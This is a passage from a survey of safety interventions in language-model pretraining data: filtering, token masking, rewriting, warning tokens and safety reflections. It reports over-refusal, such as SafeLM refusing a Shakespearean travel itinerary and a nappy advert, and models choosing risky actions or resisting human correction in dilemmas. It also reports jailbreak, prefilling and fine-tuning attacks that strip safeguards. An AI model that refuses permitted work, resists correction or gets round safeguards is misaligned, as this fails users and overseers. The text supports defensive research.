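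The evidence on dangerous requests is weaker. The team ran an automated search for text that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of requests to the clean model and 38.5% of requests to the 4chan model. A gap of that size could be due to chance with only 200 requests.

#### Limits of the 4chan experiment

The team trained these tiny models on at most 25.7 billion tokens, so the 10% share of 4chan data that worked best probably doesn't carry over to a commercial chatbot. Toxic language was also the only harm they added to the corpus. 4chan is an extreme source, whereas harmful text in a web crawl is mostly scattered among ordinary pages.

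The "clean" models were also trained on some toxic text, since Mendu and colleagues classed about 2% of C4 pages as toxic in their audit. The experiment therefore compares training on a little toxic text with training on a lot, and doesn't test complete deletion. It also lacks an important control, a model trained on the same amount of ordinary forum text, so some of the benefit could come from 4chan's short, informal conversations rather than from the abuse.

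A developer who followed this recipe would also need the later treatment to work. Anyone who could download the model and switch off the steering would have a more toxic model than if the developer had trained it on C4 alone.

### Deleting dangerous biology

The best evidence for deletion concerns technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that might help someone make a weapon. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about related laboratory knowledge that is harmless in itself.

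The filter in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* has two stages. Software first searches each document for terms from a list, which has about 6,000 entries according to the blog post on the paper. If a document contains at least two of the terms, a classifier decides whether to remove it. The two stages together used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

For the main corpus, however, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the list flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents. In the final stage of training, which used a smaller and more specialised corpus, the list alone removed 9.4% of the documents, and the list plus the classifier removed 5.0%. The classifier kept nearly half of what the list had flagged, which suggests that the list alone removes a lot of harmless biology text.

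#### What the models lost

A model that always picked the longest answer would get 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions right, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and scored above chance but below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version.

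The team found no loss on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. But it left virology and medical genomics out of its test of harmless biology because they overlap with the deleted material, and a loss is most likely in those subjects. The models were also weaker than other open models of their size, and a stronger model might lose more.

#### Fine-tuning after deletion

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and earlier safeguards usually failed after a few hundred steps of this training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on up to 305 million tokens of text about the relevant biology, and the models still did worse on the test questions than the unfiltered model.

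The researchers compared deletion with circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that scrambles a model's internal numbers when it processes harmful text. Circuit breaking matched deletion on the initial tests, but it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not change the scores of models trained without the harmful text. A platform that adapts an open model to its own service could therefore accidentally undo circuit breaking, even by fine-tuning on harmless text.

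An attacker would need little computing power to train a model on 305 million tokens, which took the team about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. Collecting the text may be harder, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

#### Facts supplied in the prompt

Models trained without the deleted text could still use information supplied in a prompt. The team wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did not. A model with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than a model with only one. No combination of safeguards withstood an attack in which the team fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

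A chatbot with web search can put the deleted text into its prompt. The added danger may be small when the user could have run the same search, but a capable model can also explain and combine what it finds. Kyle O'Brien himself has warned that filtering alone is not enough for open models and that companies may be treating it as a robust solution.

#### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, deleted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They report that this reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance and preserved useful abilities. Much of the harmful knowledge remained, however, because the 33% applies only to the model's accuracy above guessing. If guessing gets 25% of answers right and the unfiltered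 model gets 40%, a 33% reduction removes a third of the 15-point difference, and the filtered model still gets 35%.

### Deleting single tokens

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole news article about farming, even if only one paragraph is about a disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a method that removes only the relevant words. They tried to make models ignorant of medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities.

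Their classifier labels every token in the corpus as medical or not. In the simpler version of the method, called loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. The next-token loss becomes

L = −Σ m × log p(token | preceding tokens)

where m is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the stricter version, called removal, the software also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

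For the same reduction in medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. When tokens were removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These ratios overstate the method's effect, because the filter acts directly on the loss on medical text. Exams are a better guide. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical questions, with at most a slight loss in biology and none in other subjects. When they answered consumers' health questions in their own words, correctness fell by a factor of ten or more.

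#### Whether an ignorant model can refuse

One objection to deletion is that a model has to know about a danger to recognise and refuse it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model whose training data had medical tokens removed refused twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Deletion can therefore lead to over-refusal, depending on how a developer does it.

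The researchers think that a filtered model learns to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That would be enough to refuse a whole subject, but not to make finer distinctions. In another test, filtering made it harder to use the models' internal numbers to tell text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A platform would have trouble getting its chatbot to discuss one and refuse the other.

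#### Relearning and labelling errors

Compared with RMU, a post-training technique for erasing knowledge, filtering also made medicine harder to relearn, but how much harder depended on the filtering method. To bring the largest model back to the level of the unfiltered one, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, three times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. That last figure is much less encouraging than the results in *Deep Ignorance*, which also removed whole documents. However, *Deep Ignorance* measured test scores after a fixed amount of text, while this study measured how much text a full recovery required, so a developer should not assume that document filtering always gives a tenfold advantage.

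When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold for deleting text can make up for a poor classifier, but it makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

To limit the drawbacks of deletion, they also suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and teach the missing subject to a copy for vetted users. This would be far cheaper than training a second model from scratch.

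### Answers a model can work out for itself

Anthropic warns in a post on a related technique called GRAM that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an artificial setting, MedSafetyWorld, for studying a simple form of this problem.

MedSafetyWorld has 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 invented effects, some of them harmful. A forward statement names a drug and gives its effect, as a warning label does. A reverse statement names an effect and gives a drug that causes it. Only reverse statements about harmful effects count as dangerous, because they tell a reader how to hurt somebody. The team pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens of such statements, then trained them to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones.

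The team deleted every dangerous statement from one model's pretraining data. Like the others, this model refused direct requests, but when the team supplied the beginning of the answer, it completed the answer correctly for 30.6% of the dangerous questions. After the team fine-tuned it on harmless examples, it answered 43.2% of the dangerous questions. Its training data had included warnings about harmful effects and many harmless facts stated in both directions. From these, the model could apparently infer the dangerous statements by reversing the warnings.

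The team then deleted every statement that mentioned a harmful effect, including the warnings. Both attacks failed almost completely, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of this loss may come from the test's design, since MedSafetyWorld counts questions about side effects as harmless and the training data no longer contained the facts needed to answer them. A real health chatbot would have the same problem, because people need to know which medicines are unsafe to take together.

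MedSafetyWorld makes the model's task unusually easy, since the model needs only a single warning to produce a dangerous answer. Building a weapon takes many facts and practical skills, and a model is less likely to work all of them out from harmless text. But the models in MedSafetyWorld were very small, and larger ones are generally better at combining facts.

### Harmful knowledge and harmful conduct

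O'Brien and colleagues suggest that deleting harmful text can remove knowledge that helps someone do damage, such as how to make a weapon, because precise facts come from a small number of documents. They think deletion is a poor way to prevent harmful conduct that requires no precise facts, such as insulting users or complying with dangerous requests. They proposed this distinction to explain why models pretrained only on safe text had sometimes been easier to attack.

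Their own experiment with abstracts fits this account. The filtered models lacked the knowledge but readily used it when it was in the prompt, as expected, because nobody had trained them to refuse. The 4chan experiment fits too, since a model trained on more abusive text was easier to train not to produce it. Rathi and Radford offer a plausible reason for the difference. A filter can remove nearly all the specialised vocabulary of medicine, but the words in an insult also appear in harmless text, so a model can still put an insult together.

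This account does not fit the 2023 results well, because writing abuse is a form of conduct. Longpre and colleagues more than halved abusive output after harmless prompts by deleting toxic documents from the training data. Tice and colleagues also found fewer misaligned choices after removing text about AI, although post-training made the difference much smaller. Deletion evidently makes harmful conduct less common, but the model remains capable of it. Even the most strictly filtered model of 2023 had a toxic generation score of 55 after toxic prompts.

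MedSafetyWorld deals with knowledge, yet deleting the dangerous statements was not enough. The account therefore needs a further condition, that the model cannot work out the deleted facts from the text that remains. *Deep Ignorance* probably met this condition by deleting so broadly. Its list removed about one document in twelve, surely far more than contained anything dangerous, so it resembles the MedSafetyWorld filter that removed the warnings as well. Such a filter does little harm if few users need the related knowledge, as with some specialised virology, but considerable harm if many do, as with drug safety.

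Recognising abuse also requires knowledge of it. A model trained without text from antisemitic forums may not recognise Grok's phrase "every damn time" as antisemitic. This would explain why the 2023 filters reduced both abusive output and the ability to detect abuse.

With that condition, the distinction accounts for most of the results, but nobody designed these experiments to test it. They differ in model size, filter and method of attack as well as the kind of harm. A proper test would delete dangerous facts from one copy of a corpus and abusive language from another, train a model on each, then put both models through the same post-training and attacks.

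A single document can also contain both kinds of harm. In the health forum thread described earlier, the sixth reply insulted a teenager and offered a trick for fooling her doctor. Deleting the trick could keep a chatbot from learning it, if few other pages describe it and the model cannot guess it. Deleting the insult would do little to make the chatbot more polite, and a moderation model would lose an example of what it is supposed to catch.

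## Rewriting and labelling harmful text instead of deleting it

A developer can keep harmful text in the corpus and change what a model learns from it. One method, recontextualisation, is to rewrite a harmful document so that it keeps the facts and explains the harm. Another is to leave the document unchanged and add a warning, a verdict or a comment. In experiments on small language models, both methods made harmful answers harder to obtain. They are better suited to reducing harmful conduct than to removing harmful knowledge, because most of the facts stay in the corpus.

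### Scoring the documents

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined several of these methods to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages from 0 to 5 and treated each page according to its score.

| Score | Typical content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Keep |
| 1 | Mild swearing, references to alcohol | Rewrite |
| 2 | Minor insults, mild medical advice without a disclaimer | Rewrite |
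| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, brief mentions of self-harm | Rewrite |
| 4 | Slurs, conspiracy theories, encouragement of self-harm | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |
| 5 | Threats, hate speech, instructions for illegal acts | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |

Each page gets the score of its most harmful part. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample, and two cheaper models then scored the whole corpus. One was Qwen 2.5 7B, given the same instructions, and the other was an embedding classifier trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores. When the two disagreed, the higher score counted. The health forum thread would probably get a 4 because of its cruel sixth reply, so the five kind replies would be treated the same way.

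This design catches more harmful text but raises more false alarms. One model the team tried as a scorer gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure, because the article jokingly called the sun a glowing ball that sends out radiation. The team chose a better scorer, but the classifier it released still flags too much harmless text. Minder and colleagues ran that classifier on Dolma 3 and had Claude Opus 4.6 check 975 documents it had scored 5. Claude agreed with the score for 2.7% of them and judged 61% benign. The false alarms included source code, domain registration records and chemical safety data sheets.

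A false alarm could do more damage when developers rewrite flagged text than when they delete it. Deletion removes only one harmless document, but turning a safety data sheet into a refusal would teach the model to refuse a sensible question.

### Rewriting the milder pages

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each page that scored 1 to 3, using a prompt picked at random from a set of 12. The prompts specified formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and a child, usually for middle-school pupils. They included instructions to keep every core idea, explain why an idea was sensitive, and make each sentence safe even out of context. The team had earlier asked for summaries, but these lost important details, and it got better results by asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud. The rewritten corpus, SafeWeb, contains about 100 billion tokens.

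One of the original pages shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It describes the bodies of the three Black victims, notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs, and ends with prompts to sign in and comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks about an old postcard of people hanging from trees. The parent explains that the picture shows a lynching, which was a painful part of American history linked to racism, and says that everyone deserves kindness.

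The paper prints only the start of this conversation. The excerpt leaves out the town, the year, the number of victims and the trade in souvenirs, and adds trees that the original doesn't mention. The rest of the conversation may include some of the missing facts, but a model trained on the excerpt alone would learn that lynching was wrong and almost nothing about what happened in Duluth.

### Refusals, moral lessons and a warning token

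The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into short dialogues. In each one, a user asks for something harmful based on the page, and an assistant politely declines, explains the problem and, where possible, suggests an alternative. Software replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations to add variety. The team then used Llama to turn the dialogues into articles like those on educational websites, and calls these articles moral education data.

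The team also used a warning token, a marker that never appears in safe text. They inserted it at random positions in unsafe documents so that it made up 5% of their length. The model learns to predict this token like any other, so it should give the token a probability of about 5% within a harmful passage and almost zero elsewhere.

A decoding method called SafeBeam uses these probabilities while the model writes. Ordinary beam search keeps several candidate texts, extends each by one token, and retains the most probable ones. At every step, SafeBeam first discards the half of the candidates after which the warning token is most likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software retains two candidates at each step and must choose from these four:

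| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability that the warning token comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4% | Discarded |
| B | 30% | 0.1% | Retained |
| C | 20% | 3% | Discarded |
| D | 10% | 0.2% | Retained |

Ordinary beam search would have kept A and B. SafeBeam only compares candidates with each other, so if all four were harmful, it would still keep two of them. It also slows the model because it looks one token ahead for every candidate.

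### What each step contributed

Maini and colleagues added the changes one at a time to measure the effect of each. Before post-training, the model trained on raw data completed 44% of harmful prompts, and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%. All versions then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards, every version carried out almost none of the harmful requests in four standard tests.

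The difference returned when the team fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this can weaken a safeguard, as with circuit breaking. The table shows the attack success rate after this fine-tuning and, where the team reports it, the average score on nine tests of general ability.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | General ability |
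|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| + rewritten documents | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusals | 25.1% | – |
| + moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| + warning tokens and SafeBeam | about 8% | – |

Training on only the safest documents made the model easier to attack than training on everything. The team suggests that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it, which fits the results of the 4chan experiment. The filter was also extremely strict. On Dolma 3, the released classifier gives 77% of documents a score of 0, so keeping only those would discard nearly a quarter of the dataset, mostly for minor problems such as mild swearing. The result is therefore weak evidence against a narrower filter, such as one that removes only weapons instructions.

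*GR-SAP* (2026) reports a similar pattern in fine-tuning data. When a guardrail flagged a model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe, correcting those answers and training on them produced a safer model than leaving those examples out. This is probably because the flagged requests were the difficult ones, so the model had the most to learn from them.

Maini and colleagues say that moral lessons brought the largest gain, but in their own figures the lessons lowered the rate by only 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten documents. The final step lowered it by about 12 points but changed both the training data and the decoding. The tokens do seem to work better when they are added early in training, since adding them only during post-training left the rate at about 30%.

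The experiment has no control model trained on the same amount of harmless text in the same classroom and dialogue formats, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of rewriting comes from explaining harm and how much comes from the style. The refusals are easier to interpret because they train the model, across billions of tokens of web text, to do roughly what the test measures.

The main argument for rewriting is that it preserves knowledge, but there is little evidence for this. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model trained on raw data answered 35.2% of questions correctly, compared with 34.6% for the model trained on only the safest documents and 33.0% for the model whose data included rewritten documents. Deletion lowered the score very little, and rewriting did not bring it back up. However, trivia questions seldom concern lynchings or drug use, so a better test would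 use questions about the subjects of the rewritten pages.

### When to start

SafeLM was trained on the altered data from the start. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested later starts in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten documents, refusals and warning tokens after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. Until then, the models trained only on safe text, as a fourth model did throughout.

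The best starting point depended on the test and the decoding method:

| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Automated search for text that defeats refusals | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Among the base models with ordinary decoding, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. This matches the earlier finding, although the two teams overlap and used nearly the same data.

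Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning ordinary language before it learns about harm, but that SafeBeam needs a strong link between harmful text and the warning token, and this link takes longer to build. The last row of the table does not fit this explanation well, because SafeBeam protected better against the automated attack with a later start.

A later start also means less rewritten text and fewer refusals, so the study varies the amount of this data as well as its timing. The team notes that more of it did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing itself matters. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same amount at different times.

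On TriviaQA, the model trained with altered data from the start answered 12.7% of questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text. This is better evidence that rewriting preserves knowledge than anything in the SafeLM experiment. But SafeLM's comparison models scored around 35% on the same test, so the two teams must have run it differently. It is hard to say which result to trust.

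### A safety verdict every hundred words

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues criticise the random placement of SafeLM's warning tokens. A token may come before the harmful sentence it is meant to mark, so the model doesn't learn to judge what it has just written. Their method, safety reflection, puts a verdict after each passage.

Software splits every document into passages of up to about 100 words, keeping sentences whole where it can. A small guardrail model, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, labels each passage as safe or unsafe, and the software inserts the label after the passage. An unsafe label also includes the type of harm, such as violence, and is followed by an end-of-text marker. A model trained on this text learns to check its own output at regular intervals and to stop when the label is unsafe. The post-training examples also contain labels, including one on the user's request before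 the answer begins.

The team pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and attacked them in two ways. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. In a suffix attack, software searches for text that, when added to a request, makes the model comply. The table shows the share of answers that a language model classified as unsafe compliance.

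| Stage with verdicts | Prefilling | Suffix, DirectHarm4 requests | Suffix, AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Verdicts in pretraining alone gave no protection. Most of the improvement came from verdicts in post-training, which is far cheaper to change. Adding them to pretraining as well removed a large part of the remaining risk, partly because the model became better at recognising harm. With verdicts in both stages, it identified 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for verdicts in post-training only, but it also raised slightly more false alarms.

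Frequent verdicts worked best. In smaller, 360-million-parameter models, prefilling attacks succeeded 21% of the time with a verdict every 100 words and 33% of the time with one every 1,000 words.

#### Fine-tuning by an attacker

The protection also survived fine-tuning, but only when the developer controlled the process. Li and colleagues assumed that the developer would mix about 30 of its own post-training examples into a customer's data and make the model begin each answer with a verdict. The model then complied with none of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics, and with 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Without these two precautions, which anyone who downloads the model can leave out, the figures rose to 20.75% and 79.5%.

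In the same test, SafeLM's rate rose above 75% after fine-tuning on harmful examples, and was still above 60% with SafeBeam. These figures are not comparable with the 8% that Maini and colleagues report, partly because the attack was much stronger and partly because the judges used different rules. Li and colleagues counted vague answers and any sign of willingness to comply, whereas Maini and colleagues excluded vague or very short answers.

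Deletion resisted fine-tuning better in *Deep Ignorance*. This makes sense if verdicts and refusals change how a model behaves but not what it knows. Rewriting has the same weakness. In tests on MedSafetyWorld's invented drugs, prefilling succeeded on 43.0% of dangerous questions after the team rewrote the dangerous statements, compared with 30.6% after it deleted them.

### Comments in the assistant's own voice

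*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, by Minder and colleagues, adds comments that express values to training documents. The team wrote a constitution of 35 articles on topics such as honesty, dignity and safety. A language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then read the beginning of a document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, citing relevant articles. After a passage of propaganda, for example, the reflection might object to manipulation and cite the article against it.

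The reflections average 53 tokens, and a special marker introduces each one. The original text stays in the corpus, and the model still learns to predict it. Software prevents the rest of the document from drawing on the reflection, so the model does not learn to continue a news story as if an assistant had interrupted it. The team annotated every document with a score of 3 or more and an equal amount of harmless text, about 10% of all documents. The reflections make up only 0.55% of the training tokens.

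The main experiment compared five models, each with 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One model had reflections throughout pretraining, another only in a final stage, and a third in both. The other two, an ordinary model and a filtered one, had none. For the filtered model, the team switched off learning on every document that scored 3 or more. All five then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the style of the reflections.

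#### Results against the ordinary and filtered models

One test describes a situation and offers four actions, only one of which follows the constitution. The model trained with reflections throughout pretraining chose correctly 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. In a separate set of dilemmas about AI conduct, it chose the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often. Adding reflections only at the end did not produce this improvement on the dilemmas.

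On both tests, the filtered model also did worse than the models with early reflections, and it was worse than all three models with reflections at resisting attacks. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the constitution scores were 37% with reflections throughout, 30% with filtering and 26% for the ordinary model. Filtering was slightly better than no filtering there, unlike in the SafeLM result. The filter was milder, since it kept documents that scored 1 or 2, but it relied on the classifier that produces so many false alarms. A more accurate filter might have done better.

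Showing a model reflections only at the end of training was enough to protect it against attacks, and worked as well as or better than showing them throughout. This comparison is better controlled than the timing study because both models learned from the same reflections.

The smaller experiment also tested the design of the reflections. Models trained with third-person comments or plain summaries scored close to the ordinary model on the constitution test. So did a model trained with the reflections but with learning switched off on the harmful documents, which suggests that the model has to learn the harmful text and the response to it together. These comparisons are rough, though, because only 11 points separated the best model from the ordinary one.

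#### Where the reflections helped less

The improvement depended heavily on post-training in the style of the reflections. For the model with reflections in both stages, the average attack success rate was 12% with this post-training and 39% with post-training on the original answers to the same prompts. A company that adds reflections to its corpus but uses ordinary post-training data would lose much of the benefit.

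After later fine-tuning on chemistry lessons, the models' attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and those that had seen reflections early did not clearly do better. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. All the models also got worse on the constitution test and the dilemmas, but those with early reflections still did better than the others.

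The exception was the dilemmas about resisting correction by humans, where the ordinary model behaved best. The constitution test is limited because the team wrote it from the same constitution that guided the reflections. Both tests also measure the probability a model gives each option instead of letting it answer freely, since models this small often hedge or refuse. The results show which option a model prefers, which may differ from what it would do in a conversation.

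### The cost of generating text

Generating the reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), roughly twice the 6,300 needed to pretrain a 3-billion-parameter model. This overhead is proportionally smaller for larger models, because training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, while the reflections take the same compute for any model that uses the corpus. Training a 300-billion-parameter model on the same 500 billion tokens would take about 630,000 GPU-hours, and the reflections would add 2%. The developer could also reuse them for the next model.

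Rewriting whole documents requires generating far more text than writing reflections does. SafeWeb has about 37 times as many generated tokens as the 2.7 billion in the reflections. Developers therefore tend to use small models. Minder and colleagues estimated that the much larger Kimi K2.5 would need 1.7 million GPU-hours to annotate a corpus twice the size of theirs, so they used it only to judge the quality of samples.

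### Whose views the model learns

When one model rewrites 100 billion tokens, its opinions and blind spots can spread through the corpus. In the Duluth example, the parent calls lynching a "very complex issue" connected to racism and "a lack of understanding". The original page offers no explanation, so this weak account of murder by a mob came from Llama. A model trained on thousands of such conversations may learn to soften its accounts in the same way.

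Checking rewritten text for harmful sentences might not reveal harmful tendencies passed on by the model that rewrote it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) studied synthetic records of AI agents at work, some of them produced by a model with a harmful disposition. Removing the harmful actions from those records did not reduce misbehaviour in the models trained on them, but generating harmless records from the start did. The experiment shows that a generator's tendencies can survive a filter designed to catch them, but because it used a deliberately bad generator, it does not show that Llama's rewriting did any damage.

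A written constitution lets outsiders see and dispute the intended values, but how each article is applied to millions of documents still depends on the generator. For quality control, six members of Minder's team, with no outside reviewers, assessed 83 reflections and used their verdicts to tune an automated judge. The judge's agreement with them was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.55.

### Over-refusal

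Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal when they tested SafeLM on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. But Li and colleagues later found that it gave helpful answers to 88.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for their own ordinary model and 96.0% for the one with safety verdicts. SafeLM refused to write an itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style, on the grounds that this was culturally inappropriate, and refused to help with an advertisement for nappies.

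Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, while their own small models refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, the refusal rate fell to 17.3%. Most of the over-refusal therefore seems to come from SafeLM's post-training rather than from the refusals in its pretraining corpus. The new post-training also made the model easier to attack, so some of SafeLM's apparent safety had come from refusing too much.

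### Small models

The largest model in any of these experiments has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial chatbot. Some results suggest that the methods will carry over to larger models. Safety verdicts still helped at 4 billion parameters, and the advantage of early reflections over ordinary training in the AI dilemmas grew from 2.2 points in the smaller experiment to 18.2 in the larger one. However, that comparison covers only two experiments, and the larger model was also trained on five times as much text.

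Other results suggest that larger models may need fewer safety verdicts in their pretraining data. Among models trained on verdicts only in post-training, the larger ones were better at recognising harm and closed much of the gap with models that had verdicts in pretraining. Li and colleagues suggest that a large model might need verdicts in only the later part of its pretraining corpus, which would save money.

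None of the four teams tested whether the benefits survive the long reinforcement learning that commercial models now go through, and Minder and colleagues list this as an open problem. At least one developer, Reflection AI, still relies on more conventional methods. It filtered Beam's pretraining data and left the rest of the safety work to post-training, in which a separate safety model served as one of two teachers.

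## Coverage of languages, cultures and viewpoints

Most experiments on deleting or rewriting harmful text have used English, while large platforms serve people in dozens of languages. Adding text in other languages gives a model more examples to learn from, but smaller languages have little text online, and much of it is of poor quality. Coverage of viewpoints also depends on who rates the model's answers, because raters disagree about what is harmful.

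### Measuring breadth

A count of languages says little about a corpus, since 199 of its 200 languages may together make up 1% of the text. The effective number of sources takes the shares into account:

effective number = exp(−Σ p log p)

Here p is the share of each source and the logarithm is natural. Three equal sources give 3. Shares of 90%, 5% and 5% give about 1.5, so that corpus is about half as broad as one with three equal sources. The same formula works for topics, countries or authors.

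*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, a February 2026 paper, compares the languages of Common Crawl's pages with the number of people who speak them:

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of the world's speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% |
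| French | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% |

*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that the English share of the July 2026 crawl fell slightly to 40.6%, while Turkish made up 1.35%, Persian 0.70% and Arabic 0.65%.

According to statistics Common Crawl publishes on Hugging Face, its software can recognise 160 languages. The eight languages in the table account for 75% of pages. Even if the other 152 shared the remaining 25% equally, the effective number of languages would be only 19, and the real figure must be lower because their shares are very unequal.

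These figures count pages by their main language, and a page can contain more than one. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that 35.9% of pages in a sample from August 2026 were only in English, 37.3% had no English, and 25.0% combined English with another language. The effective number also treats every pair of languages as equally different, so Danish adds as much to a Norwegian corpus as Swahili would.

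### Sampling some languages more heavily

Developers can change the shares without collecting any new text. If language i has n_i tokens, a common rule gives it this share of the training data:

p_i = n_i^α ÷ Σ n_j^α

With α = 1, every language keeps its natural share, and with α = 0, all languages get equal shares. Suppose a corpus has 900 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili, and the developer trains a model on 901 billion tokens.

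| α | Swahili share | Passes through the Swahili text | Effective number of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.85% | 8 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 29 | 1.15 |
| 0.3 | 11.5% | 104 | 1.43 |
| 0 | 50% | 450 | 2.00 |

At α = 0.3 the mixture looks much broader, but the model trains about 100 times on the same billion Swahili tokens, including any hateful pages among them.

The value 0.3 comes from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which tested the rule on a model for 100 languages. Higher values of α helped English and French but hurt Swahili and Urdu, and 0.3 gave the best overall results. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still uses it. That study's training mixture covers 200 languages, and English makes up only 5.68% of the data.

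Some developers find that this worsens results too much in the larger languages. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model for which the team tried lowering α from 0.7 to 0.3. Perplexity (lower is better) fell from 3.55 to 3.22 in the low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text, but rose in all the high-resource languages, in one case from 7.47 to 8.42. The team cared more about the high-resource languages, so it dropped the idea.

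Adding more languages does little harm by itself; the damage seems to come from taking tokens away from the larger languages. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) kept English at 40% of a 100-billion-token corpus and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural shares, the loss on English text was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 of them. With α of about 0.3, which gives smaller languages a larger share, the loss rose only from 2.675 to 2.707. When the total number of tokens was fixed, results in the other languages began to worsen once English took more than about 40%. When English was instead added to a fixed 90 billion tokens in other languages, their results did not worsen even with English at 60%.

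### What repetition costs

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that repeating data helps, with diminishing returns, and many developers concluded from it that about four passes was the limit. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the returns more closely by comparing repeated text with fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes in models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten in models with 300.

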